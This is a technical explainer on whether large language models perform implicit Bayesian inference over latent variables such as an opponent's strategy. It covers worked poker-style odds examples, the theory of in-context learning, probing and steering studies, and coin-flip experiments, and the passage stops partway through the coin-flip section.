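# Implicit Bayesian inference over hidden states in large language models, and what prompting reveals of it

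## Inferring a hidden strategy with Bayes' rule

Implicit Bayesian inference is one account of how a large language model predicts the next words of a text. On this account, the model infers something the text does not state and revises that guess with each new piece of evidence, roughly as probability theory prescribes. If this revision happens, it is an unprogrammed by-product of learning to predict. The text may be a biography, a run of coin flips or a record of an opponent's moves in a card game. In the card game, the unstated thing is the opponent's strategy, and some researchers write prompts that ask a model to infer it and play accordingly.

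A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, to give more probability to the tokens that actually come next. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that accurate prediction requires inferences about the events the words describe, as well as about which words go together. After training, the model continues a text supplied by the user, called the prompt.

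Models often get better at a task when the prompt contains examples of it, with no change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, illustrate it with a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early large model, gave the highest probability to "Polish", though nothing in the prompt mentioned nationalities as the task. Xie and colleagues explain this ability with a proof about an idealised kind of training text, but *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that the proof does not extend to arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use "in-context learning" more broadly, for any way in which a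 model uses its context to predict better, which includes using a list of an opponent's past moves.

### One opponent, two types

Suppose that an opponent in a betting game can only raise or call. An aggressive opponent raises 70% of the time and a cautious one 30% of the time, regardless of what has happened before. The player cannot see which type the opponent is, so the type is a latent variable, an unobserved cause of what the player observes. Before the first hand, the player considers the two types equally likely, so the prior probability of each is one half.

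The opponent raises, raises, calls and raises. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if a given hypothesis is true. For the aggressive type it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.1029, and for the cautious type 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.0189. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to one. What comes out is the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence:

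$$P(\text{aggressive} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1029}{0.5 \times 0.1029 + 0.5 \times 0.0189} \approx 0.84$$

The calculation is easier in odds. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the two likelihoods, which statisticians call the Bayes factor. Here the prior odds are 1 to 1, each raise multiplies them by 7/3, and each call multiplies them by 3/7. After three raises and a call, the call cancels one raise and the odds are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.84. Observations of this sort are exchangeable, so the order of the actions carries no information about the type.

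Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. A raise adds ln(7/3), about 0.847, to the log odds for the aggressive type, and a call subtracts the same amount, so the four actions bring the total from 0 to about 1.69. The prior sets the starting point but does not affect the size of each step. A player who began with a 20% probability for the aggressive type would end at 0.58 instead of 0.84, yet each raise would still add 0.847 to the log odds. An observer can therefore distinguish an odd prior from faulty updating by looking at a series of beliefs, but not from a single belief. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) score language models in a game against one of two opponent types by comparing the shift in a model's log odds after each action with the shift that the two strategies imply.

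To forecast the next action, the player needs one more step. Settling on the likelier type would give a forecast of 0.70 for another raise, and would ignore the 16% chance that the opponent is cautious. The posterior predictive averages over both types, with their posterior probabilities as weights:

$$0.84 \times 0.7 + 0.16 \times 0.3 \approx 0.64$$

The same calculation applies outside language models. Psychologists have long given people a version of it, in which chips are drawn one at a time from one of two bags with different colour mixtures and the subject estimates after each draw which bag it is. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) presents a poker method that starts with a prior over opponents' strategies, computes a posterior from observed play, and then chooses a response to that posterior. A program like this has explicit code for the update. A language model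 has no such code, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does anything comparable.

### Good forecasts without any types

A model's forecast alone is weak evidence that it infers the opponent's strategy. If it is shown the record and gives another raise a probability near 0.64, it could be using a much simpler rule. Two such rules give similar forecasts. The raw frequency rule forecasts the share of raises so far, which is 3/4, or 0.75. Add-one smoothing adds one raise and one call to the observed counts, and forecasts (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67. Both rules use only counts of actions and don't represent whether the opponent is aggressive or cautious.

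| Actions so far | Posterior for aggressive | Two-type Bayesian forecast of a raise | Add-one smoothing | Raw frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | undefined |
| raise | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| raise, raise | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| raise, raise, call | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| raise, raise, call, raise | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

After four actions the Bayesian forecast and the add-one forecast differ by about 0.03, and a model that answered 0.65 would fit either. A researcher could also easily infer a belief from a forecast that was made without one. If they assumed that the add-one rule weighed the two types, they could solve for the posterior that yields its forecast of 0.67 and get 0.92 for "aggressive", although the rule contains no such number. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem in the coin-flip test in *BayesBench*,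 where the model's forecast of the next flip is a single number. They note that the model's full posterior over the coin's bias can't be recovered from that number, so they compare only averages.

The two rules' forecasts differ more when the record is longer or more lopsided. After 20 raises in a row, add-one smoothing forecasts 0.95, while the two-type forecast cannot go above 0.70, however long the run. After 55 raises and 45 calls, add-one smoothing forecasts 0.55. Because raises outnumber calls by ten, the two-type player puts the odds on "aggressive" at roughly 4,800 to 1 and forecasts 0.70. If the opponent in fact raises 55% of the time, both of this player's hypotheses are false, so the player forecasts worse than add-one smoothing despite applying Bayes' rule correctly.

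Add-one smoothing also has a Bayesian reading. If the player drops the two types and treats every raise rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand, the posterior predictive is exactly the add-one formula, which Samanta and colleagues use as the correct answer in the coin-flip test. Wurgaft and colleagues studied the same contrast in small transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) trained to predict draws from urns of coloured balls. One candidate strategy is to keep a posterior over the particular urns seen in training and average their contents, much like the two-type player. The other is to count colours and add imaginary draws. Which strategy a network came to resemble depended on how many urns the training data contained and how long training went on. Both strategies are Bayesian but use different priors, so a statement that a model "is Bayesian" is incomplete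 unless it specifies the prior.

Ku and colleagues frame the difficulty using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves (along with its ideal solution), the procedure the system uses, and the physical parts that carry out that procedure. Bayes' rule can describe the ideal solution, but a network may approximate that solution by a quite different procedure. Agreement with the rule is still informative, because it narrows down the possible procedures and makes the exceptions worth studying. But *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) warns that it is tempting to assume something like Bayes' rule is running inside a system whose behaviour fits Bayesian inference.

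Actions are weaker evidence than forecasts. Suppose the player can take a sure gain of one chip, or can set a trap that wins three chips if the opponent raises and loses two if the opponent calls. The best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given the player's belief about the opponent. If the player forecasts a 0.64 chance of a raise, the trap is worth about 1.2 chips on average, so it is the best response. It is also the best response at 0.67 and 0.75, so an observer who saw only the move could not tell which of the three rules the player used.

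### Two meanings of "hidden state"

The literature on this subject uses "hidden state" for two unrelated things. *Enhancing Language Model Rationality with Bi-Directional Deliberation Reasoning* (2024) tests a prompting method on poker, and its prompt has a line headed "Inferred Hidden State of Opponent". The hidden state there is a latent variable, a fact about the opponent that the player cannot see. Sobotka and colleagues use "hidden states" for the vectors that a network computes in its intermediate layers as it processes a text. The unambiguous name for these vectors is activations.

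Xie and colleagues use the phrase "hidden state" in another setting, that of hidden Markov models, which move through unobserved states and emit a token at each one. These states belong to the process that generates the text, not to the network that reads it, so they too are latent variables.

The ambiguity of "hidden state" matters because every language model has activations, even if it infers nothing. Whether those activations carry information about the opponent's type is an empirical question, but using the same phrase for both can make it look like a matter of definition.

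### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that a language model performs implicit Bayesian inference about an opponent may mean that its forecasts match Bayesian ones, that its activations encode something like a posterior, or that a suitable prompt can make it state or use such a posterior. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

The claim about forecasts is the easiest to test. The test requires a task with a known exact answer and records on which rival rules disagree, such as the run of 20 raises. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) provides this kind of evidence. It compares models' estimates of a coin's bias with Bayesian updates as flips accumulate, and attributes most of the error to poor priors rather than faulty updating. Even a perfect match would describe only the model's outputs, and a network that kept two counters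 could produce the same match.

Researchers usually test the claim about activations with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a variable, such as the opponent's type, from a model's activations. The resulting estimate is called a decoded belief. The probe might do the inference itself, since the opponent's actions are in the prompt and the activations may simply encode them. Sobotka and colleagues checked this by training an equally simple predictor on the raw game record. It performed nearly as well as the probe only when predicting how often the opponent chose each action, which takes little more than counting. It stayed near chance when predicting the opponent's type, so in that case the activations held something the model had already worked out.

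Even then, a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets out four increasingly difficult requirements. A Bayesian decision maker should act as Bayes' rule recommends, represent the right beliefs, act because of those beliefs, and turn them into choices in the right way. Probes address representation. To test whether the beliefs cause the choices, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the choices change. Tsvilodub and colleagues did this with a model from earlier work, trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian recommender of flights. The model did well on action and representation but only partly met the causal requirement.

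The natural evidence for the claim about prompts is a stated belief, the hypothesis or probability that a model gives in words when asked. But a model can reach a correct stated belief by writing out the calculation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a prior, a full description of the likelihoods and a set of experimental results, and asked for the posterior over eight invented classes of protein. Models that had to answer at once did badly. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, came very close to the exact posterior in the version of the task that has an exact formula. This ability is useful in a card game, but it is explicit calculation, like the arithmetic with 7/3 above, and does not show what the same model does when it simply predicts the next move.

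A poor stated belief also doesn't show that the activations lack a better one. Sobotka and colleagues found that probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five hidden quantities they tested. A separate test is needed to show whether the model uses the belief it states. This test checks whether the model's action is the best response to that belief, and whether the action changes when the belief does. A higher score after a change of prompt doesn't show that the model used its belief, because the new wording might have helped in some other way, such as by getting the model to read the payoffs more carefully.

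## Why training on next-word prediction could produce inference about hidden causes

The theoretical case for implicit Bayesian inference starts with the training text, in which most documents keep to one subject and one form. A biography that has given a name and a nationality will probably give an occupation next, while a recipe almost certainly won't. Knowing the kind of document therefore helps to predict the next word, even though the text never states it, and a predictor that tracks it will score better in training than one that ignores it.

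The score is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the true probabilities of the next token are *p* and the model forecasts *q*, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first term is the uncertainty that no predictor can remove. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far *q* is from *p*, and is zero only when they are equal. Training therefore pushes the forecast towards the true probability of the next token given everything before it.

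Suppose the training text consists of betting records, half from the aggressive opponents of the earlier example and half from the cautious ones. Of all the records that begin raise, raise, call, raise, about 64% continue with another raise, so a forecast of 0.64 minimises the loss. This is also the posterior predictive probability of a raise. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) derives the same result for any data in which a latent variable is drawn from a prior and a sequence then depends on it. With unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect optimisation, the network's forecast is the posterior predictive. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network, because the network learns to match the frequencies in the data, and these already follow the rule.

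This argument covers only the network's outputs, and only for sequences that resemble the training data, which prompts often don't. For example, a prompt might list a German physicist and an Indian lawyer and then give an unfinished sentence about Marie Curie, a sequence people wouldn't normally write in a document.

### The argument for prompts

Xie and colleagues tried to prove that in-context learning can work despite this mismatch. They assume that every training document comes from a hidden Markov model. At each position, such a model moves from its current unobserved state to a new one, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. It then emits a token with probabilities that depend on the new state. In a toy biography, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", and the tokens would be particular names, countries and jobs.

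A latent concept, written θ, fixes the transition probabilities. Under one concept, the text might move from name to nationality to occupation, and under another, from name to birthplace to date. The process draws one concept from a prior *p*(θ) for each document, so the training text as a whole is a mixture of hidden Markov models. The concept stays constant within a document while the state changes from token to token. In a card game, the concept would correspond to the opponent's strategy, and the state to the card they currently hold.

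A predictor that fits this mixture perfectly can't simply pick a concept. It must average over all of them:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\, p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta$$

This is the posterior predictive again, with concepts in place of opponent types. Now let the prompt contain *n* examples that all share one true concept, θ\*. By Bayes' rule, the weight on any other concept is proportional to its prior times

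$$\exp\big(n \cdot r_n(\theta)\big), \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

Here *r* is the average log likelihood ratio per example. For the true concept it is zero, so the factor stays at 1. If *r* settles at a negative number for every other concept, their weights shrink exponentially and only θ\* is left in the average. In the betting example with an aggressive opponent, *r* for the cautious type is about −0.34 per action, so after 20 actions its weight is typically about a thousandth of the aggressive type's.

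The mismatch complicates this. The jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is improbable under every concept, but it may be less improbable under a wrong one, and it recurs at every join between examples. Xie and colleagues therefore require that the evidence inside each example outweigh the distortion at its edges. They call this condition distinguishability. For examples of *k* tokens, it must hold for every wrong concept θ that

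$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side adds up how strongly, on average, each token of an example favours the true concept over θ. The right side bounds the errors caused by how examples start and by the delimiters, such as line breaks, between them. Longer examples increase the left side and leave the right side unchanged.

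The predictor in the betting game can infer the wrong type. Suppose that a prompt lists hands with one action each, and that the formatting between hands is 1.5 times as likely in text about cautious players as in text about aggressive ones. For each hand, the action adds about 0.34 to the log odds that the player is aggressive, which is the true type, but the formatting subtracts about 0.41. More hands therefore make the predictor more confident in the wrong type. With two actions per hand, the actions add about 0.68, and the predictor converges on the right type.

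Under distinguishability, as *n* grows, the most probable next token under the training distribution becomes the most probable one in the task. The guarantee covers the top-ranked token but not its probability. For cases where some concepts are too similar to distinguish, Xie and colleagues prove a weaker result under additional conditions: the excess error falls roughly in proportion to 1/*k*. They reason that concepts that are hard to tell apart produce similar text, so confusing them adds little error.

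The proof needs several more assumptions. The model must fit the training distribution exactly. The true concept must be in the family that generated the training text, with a prior above zero. The start of each example must resemble what follows a delimiter in training, and no delimiter may be much more likely under a wrong concept than under the true one. The true concept must also give every transition between states some minimum probability, since otherwise a single zero-probability transition in the prompt would rule it out. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real web text. The proof shows that in-context learning can arise from ordinary prediction, which was unexplained in 2021, but it doesn't show that a given language model learns this way.

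### Testing the theory on artificial text

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on GINC, an artificial dataset they built so that they would know the latent concepts. Its 1,000 training documents contain about 10 million tokens in total and are drawn from an equal mixture of five hidden Markov models. They trained transformers on it, and also LSTMs, an older type of network that reads tokens one at a time and keeps a running summary. The test prompts contained between 0 and 64 examples, each 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens long. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts.

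The ablations are better evidence than the improvement with more examples, which many theories predict. When Xie and colleagues trained a transformer on documents from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt no longer improved its accuracy. With only one concept, training didn't require the network to learn to infer which one applied. In-context learning also failed when the training text contained every possible transition between tokens but in random arrangement, so exposure to varied sequences wasn't enough. It failed again on prompts from five new concepts that were absent from training, consistent with the assumption that the true concept must be in the family.

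Other results fit the theory less well. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 long examples, a 12-layer transformer reached 81% accuracy and a 16-layer one 85%, although both had the same loss on held-out documents. An LSTM with a slightly worse loss reached 96%. In the theory, in-context accuracy follows from the fit to the training distribution, but here accuracy varied while the fit barely changed. This is probably because prompts are so rare under the training distribution that the average loss hardly constrains how a network handles them, so its architecture can affect accuracy. Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40%.

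### From concepts to opponents

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *K-Level Reasoning*, carry the argument over to games. Their method prompts a model to predict the other players' moves before it chooses its own, and they offer a short derivation of why the predictions should improve over time. Opponent *j* follows a hidden strategy θ\*, which gives the probability of each action *a* in the current situation *E*. The model sees the opponent's history *H*, a list of past situations and moves. Its forecast is then

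$$P(a \mid E, H) = \int P(a \mid E, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid H)\, d\theta$$

As the game goes on, the posterior *P*(θ | *H*) concentrates on θ\*, so the forecast converges on the opponent's true probabilities.

The formula is the one for concepts with "strategy" in place of "concept", but the original proof doesn't carry over. Zhang and colleagues state that in-context learning "can be formally defined as implicit Bayesian inference" and cite Xie and colleagues, who proved a result about an idealised predictor under the conditions above. If the model's behaviour is Bayesian by definition, the derivation can't be evidence that it is Bayesian. The conclusion is also stronger than the original because it covers the probabilities of all the opponent's actions, not only which action is most likely. If an opponent raises 70% of the time, a forecast of 51% still ranks the actions correctly. But the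 trap described earlier, which wins three chips against a raise and loses two against a call, is worth 1.5 chips at the true probability and only 0.55 at the forecast probability, so a player using that forecast would wrongly take the sure chip.

Even a perfect Bayesian can only be expected to converge on a player's strategy if that strategy stays fixed. If the player becomes more cautious after a loss, the earlier evidence is misleading unless the hypotheses include rules for changing tactics. Hypotheses about an adaptive opponent must include such rules.

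The strategy must also be identifiable from the situations that come up. Suppose that two types of opponent both raise 70% of the time in small pots, but only one of them folds to a large bet. If nobody ever makes a large bet, the likelihood ratio between these types is 1 for every hand, so even a thousand hands won't change the prior odds. Forecasts for small pots will be excellent, but the forecast of how the opponent responds to the first large bet, which may be the decision that matters most, will still depend on those prior odds.

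Inference also depends on coverage, meaning whether the prior gives the true strategy any weight. If it doesn't, the posterior can't recover that strategy and will usually concentrate on whichever available strategy best predicts the record. This is why the two-type player forecast 0.70 for an opponent who raised 55% of the time. For language models, coverage depends on the training text. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a prompt as evidence on which a Bayesian predictor conditions, and conclude that no prompt can adapt such a predictor to certain tasks, which instead require a change to its weights.

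Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real interactions are finite and that in-context learning depends on the model's ability, so they test the prediction empirically. A short record matters more when the candidate strategies are similar. Their two game-theory tasks last ten rounds. Ten actions from an opponent who raises 70% of the time typically yield odds of about 30 to 1 against the 30% type, which is enough to tell them apart. If the two candidates raise 55% and 45% of the time, ten actions typically yield odds of only 1.2 to 1, so a result that holds in the limit of infinitely many actions is of no practical use there.

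### Weighted votes and learned algorithms

Two other accounts of in-context learning, from 2022 and 2023, are more about the procedure inside the network than about the predictions it should make.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, start from an objection to Xie and colleagues. Exact inference on a prompt from a hidden Markov model takes a chain of matrix multiplications that lengthens with every example, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They propose that the network takes a weighted vote instead:

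$$\text{forecast} = w_1 y_1 + \dots + w_n y_n, \qquad w_i = \frac{K(x, x_i)}{K(x, x_1) + \dots + K(x, x_n)}$$

The kernel *K* measures how similar the new case *x* is to each past case *x*ᵢ, and the outcomes *y*ᵢ of more similar cases get more weight. One layer of attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from earlier tokens, can compute roughly this weighted average. Han and colleagues prove, under assumptions adapted from Xie and colleagues, that the Bayesian forecast approaches such an average as examples accumulate, apart from an error that depends on how far the task differs from the training distribution.

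Han and colleagues also looked for the weighted vote in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on a task of labelling sentences as positive or negative. They averaged the example labels using the attention weights of single attention heads, the parallel units within a layer. For the best heads, the result matched the model's own answer up to 89% of the time. They point out that the account doesn't explain sensitivity to the order of examples, because a weighted vote ignores order.

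Another limit is that the formula, taken literally, can only return labels that occur in the examples, so a prompt that mentions German and Indian can never yield "Polish". The nationality example needs something that represents the task separately from its labels. Opponent records rarely expose this limit, because most available actions already appear in them. A vote over hands in identical situations is the same as the raw frequency rule.

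The other account is that the network runs a learning algorithm on the examples. Most of this work uses linear regression, in which each prompt lists pairs of inputs and outputs related by unknown coefficients, and the network must predict the next output. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) gives a construction in which attention layers improve an estimate of those coefficients by gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that engineers use to train networks. It also presents evidence that transformers trained on simple regression arrive at this construction. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they use a faster, second-order method instead. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) combines the two accounts by proposing that transformers may learn to classify by gradient descent with a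 kernel.

In regression, gradient descent and ridge regression can give the same forecasts as Bayesian inference, though people often present them as alternatives to it. *Context Collapse* (2026), in a review of the theories, describes experiments by Akyürek and colleagues in which transformers emulated gradient descent and ridge regression, which fits coefficients with a penalty on large values. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that, with a bell-shaped prior on the coefficients and bell-shaped noise, the ridge estimate is the mean of the Bayesian posterior if the penalty has the right strength. A network that runs ridge regression with that penalty therefore makes the Bayesian point forecast for that prior without representing a set of hypotheses. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*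 (2025) likewise notes many results in which gradient descent approximates a Bayes-optimal predictor. Finding gradient descent inside a network would therefore show how it computes a forecast, but not whether the forecast is Bayesian.

### When networks memorise and when they generalise

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) poses a more direct challenge, using transformers trained on different numbers of regression tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the network closely matched the Bayesian estimator that assumes only those tasks, and it failed on new ones. Above a threshold of a few thousand tasks, it departed from that estimator and solved tasks it had never seen. The paper calls this non-Bayesian because the optimal forecast for the training data would still assume one of the training tasks. GINC looks like the low-diversity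 case, since it has five concepts and models trained on it fail on new ones.

Wurgaft and colleagues, who saw the same shift in their urn experiments, count both strategies as Bayesian. They call the first the memorising predictor and the second the generalising predictor, whose prior covers the whole distribution from which the experimenters drew the training tasks. What needs explaining is why a network would generalise when memorising gives a lower training loss. Their answer is that networks favour simple solutions, and a list of training tasks gets more complex as it gets longer. They express a network's preference as log odds, just as for opponent types:

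$$\log \frac{P(\text{memorise})}{P(\text{generalise})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta C(D)$$

*N* is the number of training steps and *D* the number of tasks. ΔL is how much memorising lowers average loss compared with generalising, and ΔC is how much complexity it adds, estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The remaining symbols are constants fitted to the networks' behaviour. Early in training *N* is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As *N* grows, the loss term comes to outweigh the complexity term and the network switches to memorising, which explains why some networks learn to handle new tasks and later lose the ability. With more tasks, the complexity penalty is larger and the switch comes later.

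The same three constants, fitted to part of the data from 11 training runs, also predicted the networks' behaviour in conditions left out of the fit. Across 72 maps of behaviour against training time and number of tasks, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression forecasts, and it did about as well on draws from urns. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks memorised more and that, at high task diversity, networks slowly drifted towards memorising. The 2023 paper had concluded that further training at high diversity only brought the network closer to generalising.

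This evidence is limited because Wurgaft and colleagues chose settings in which two predictors account for nearly all behaviour, and they modelled forecasts only on sequences like those in training. "Posterior" here describes the outcome of training as if a Bayesian learner had weighed two strategies, but nobody has found a network that actually weighs them.

Aswadi and colleagues reproduced both patterns, the threshold and the later loss of generalisation, with a method that recovers beliefs instead of comparing forecasts. Different beliefs can produce the same next forecast. A player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to be the 70% or the 30% type forecasts a 50% chance of a raise, and so does a player who is certain that the opponent raises half the time. The spread of longer simulations reveals which belief a player holds. If each player generates many runs of a thousand further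 moves from their own forecasts, the first player's runs will end up near either 70% or 30% raises, while the second's will all end up near 50%.

Aswadi and colleagues applied this procedure, called predictive Monte Carlo, to small transformers. For a network trained on coins of every bias, the beliefs recovered from an empty prompt closely matched the training prior, and those recovered from a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros closely matched the correct posterior. In the urn task, the recovered beliefs showed the shift from memorising to generalising at a prompt length where the forecasts didn't show it. In regression on unfamiliar prompts, however, the recovered beliefs matched neither reference posterior. They can't tell whether the network or the method was at fault, because the method assumes that the order of observations doesn't affect the network's predictions, and this may not be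 true of real networks. No one knows whether the method works on large language models either.

In a card game, a model that memorised would match the opponent's record to player types familiar from the training text, while a model that generalised would estimate the opponent's tendencies from scratch. Their forecasts would differ after a long run of raises, as the two-type forecast and add-one smoothing did. The small-network results show that ordinary training can produce either approach, but they don't show which to expect from a large language model, because nobody can count the distinct "tasks" in web text.

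### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) applies the log-odds picture to a large language model. It compares two ways of changing the model's behaviour, putting examples in the prompt and activation steering. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it processes text. The vector is the model's average activations on texts that show a trait minus its average activations on texts that don't.

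In the main experiments, the prompt contained up to 128 yes-or-no questions, all answered in the manner of a persona that the model wouldn't normally adopt. Bigelow and colleagues measured the probability that the model would answer the next question in the same manner. They modelled its log odds as

$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where *N* is the number of examples, *m* is the strength of steering, and *a*, *b*, γ and α are fitted constants. Examples act as evidence, and steering shifts the starting point by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, as a change of prior would. With Llama-3.1-8B, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98.

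The formula also predicts when behaviour will flip. For example, if the starting log odds *b* were −6, γ were 1 and α were 0.5, the model would need 36 examples without steering before the persona became the more likely choice. Steering that added 2 to the log odds would cut this to 16. The predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97.

The exponent makes the formula differ from standard Bayesian updating. In the two-type game, each raise adds 0.847 to the log odds, so 100 raises count for 100 times as much as one. In the formula, with α at 0.5, 100 examples count for only ten times as much as one. Bigelow and colleagues base this discount on earlier findings about how forecasts improve with longer prompts. They don't derive it from Bayes' rule, though someone could defend it as a sensible response to examples that aren't independent.

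The good fit doesn't establish that the language model holds a belief about a persona, either. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of an answer that matches the persona equals the probability of the persona, so they never measure the belief separately from the behaviour. Any process in which the effects of examples and steering add in log odds would fit equally well. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, covers only two alternatives at a time, and fails for very strong steering. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Still, the formula makes specific, testable predictions about a real language model, which the theory of hidden Markov models did not.

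### Evidence that could separate the accounts

If different procedures can give the same forecasts, useful experiments change one ingredient, such as the prior, and leave the rest alone. In small networks, researchers can retrain on a different mixture of opponents and check whether every forecast moves by the amount that Bayes' rule implies. A plain vote over the examples would not be affected by this change. The test is much harder in a large model because, as *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out, researchers neither know nor control the latent variable that in-context learning averages over. That paper proposes training a transformer to infer the prior from additional datasets placed in its context. Martingale tests, which check a model's forecasts against one another, do not require researchers to know the prior.

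Another approach is to intervene on the inferred task itself. Tang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples shared a factual relation, then corrupted versions with inconsistent examples. Copying about 70 of the model's 4,096 activation dimensions from the intact run into the corrupted one restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all the remaining dimensions restored none. Swapping in the activations for a different relation shifted the answers towards that relation.

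This is good evidence that the model condenses the examples into a representation of the task and uses it, which a simple vote over labels wouldn't require. But it doesn't show whether that representation is a posterior or a single best guess, such as a regression estimate. Evidence for a posterior would require prompts that fit two possible relations, and activations that vary with the odds between them.

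The most recent results complicate the idea that good predictions come from recovering the hidden cause. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four open models from 2024 and early 2025 either 100 or 200 labelled examples of a logical rule, such as one requiring two attributes to have particular levels. They checked that the examples left only one possible rule, so a Bayesian with a prior over those rules would get every new case right. The models got 67% to 83% right when they answered directly. When asked for the rule, they almost never gave the correct one. Applying the rules they gave classified only 50% to 63% of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The models typically listed about seven attributes as relevant when at most four were.

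Averaging over many hypotheses could explain part of this, since a network that averages doesn't have to pick out one rule to report. But it could explain the errors in direct prediction only if the models had a poor prior or updated badly. A weighted vote over similar cases would explain both results more simply, although Liu and colleagues didn't test for one.

A model can also learn to name a hidden cause without using it to predict. After a smaller model was trained only to state the rules, it stated 96% of new ones correctly, but its direct predictions fell to chance. Training on both tasks together brought accuracy on each to about 97%.

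## How closely model predictions match exact Bayesian ones

Researchers who generate the data can calculate the correct forecast and compare a model's forecast with it. The simplest test uses flips of a coin with unknown bias. Estimating that bias is the same problem as estimating how often a poker opponent raises, if the rate is fixed. Harder tests use a hidden state that changes over time, or have the model continue the sequence by itself.

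### Coin flips

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* covers small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Most came in two versions, a base model trained only to predict text and an instruction-tuned model trained further to follow requests. The researchers read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from the network's output, so the models couldn't write out a calculation first, and then rescaled the two probabilities to sum to one.

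The test of the models' priors used 50 phrasings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", with no earlier flips. Every model favoured heads. With an added sentence stating how often the coin landed on heads, the base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the stated bias. The instruction-tuned models did slightly better, mostly when the sentence described a coin that always or never landed on heads.

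Actual flips in the prompt had more effect. As few as three brought the forecasts markedly closer to the true bias, although a gap remained even after 100. In the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the larger models were if anything worse at using the flips. Stating an opponent's raise rate in a prompt may therefore improve a model's immediate forecast less than listing a few recorded actions. Models that can reason in writing differ, since those in Filbry and colleagues' protein task used stated probabilities almost perfectly.

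To study the updates themselves, the researchers built a sequence of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. An observer who took the coin to be fixed would end with a forecast near 0.50, because about half of all the flips were heads. The models gave more weight to recent flips than that observer would. The paper describes their behaviour with counts that decay:

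$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + h, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + (1-h), \qquad \text{forecast} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

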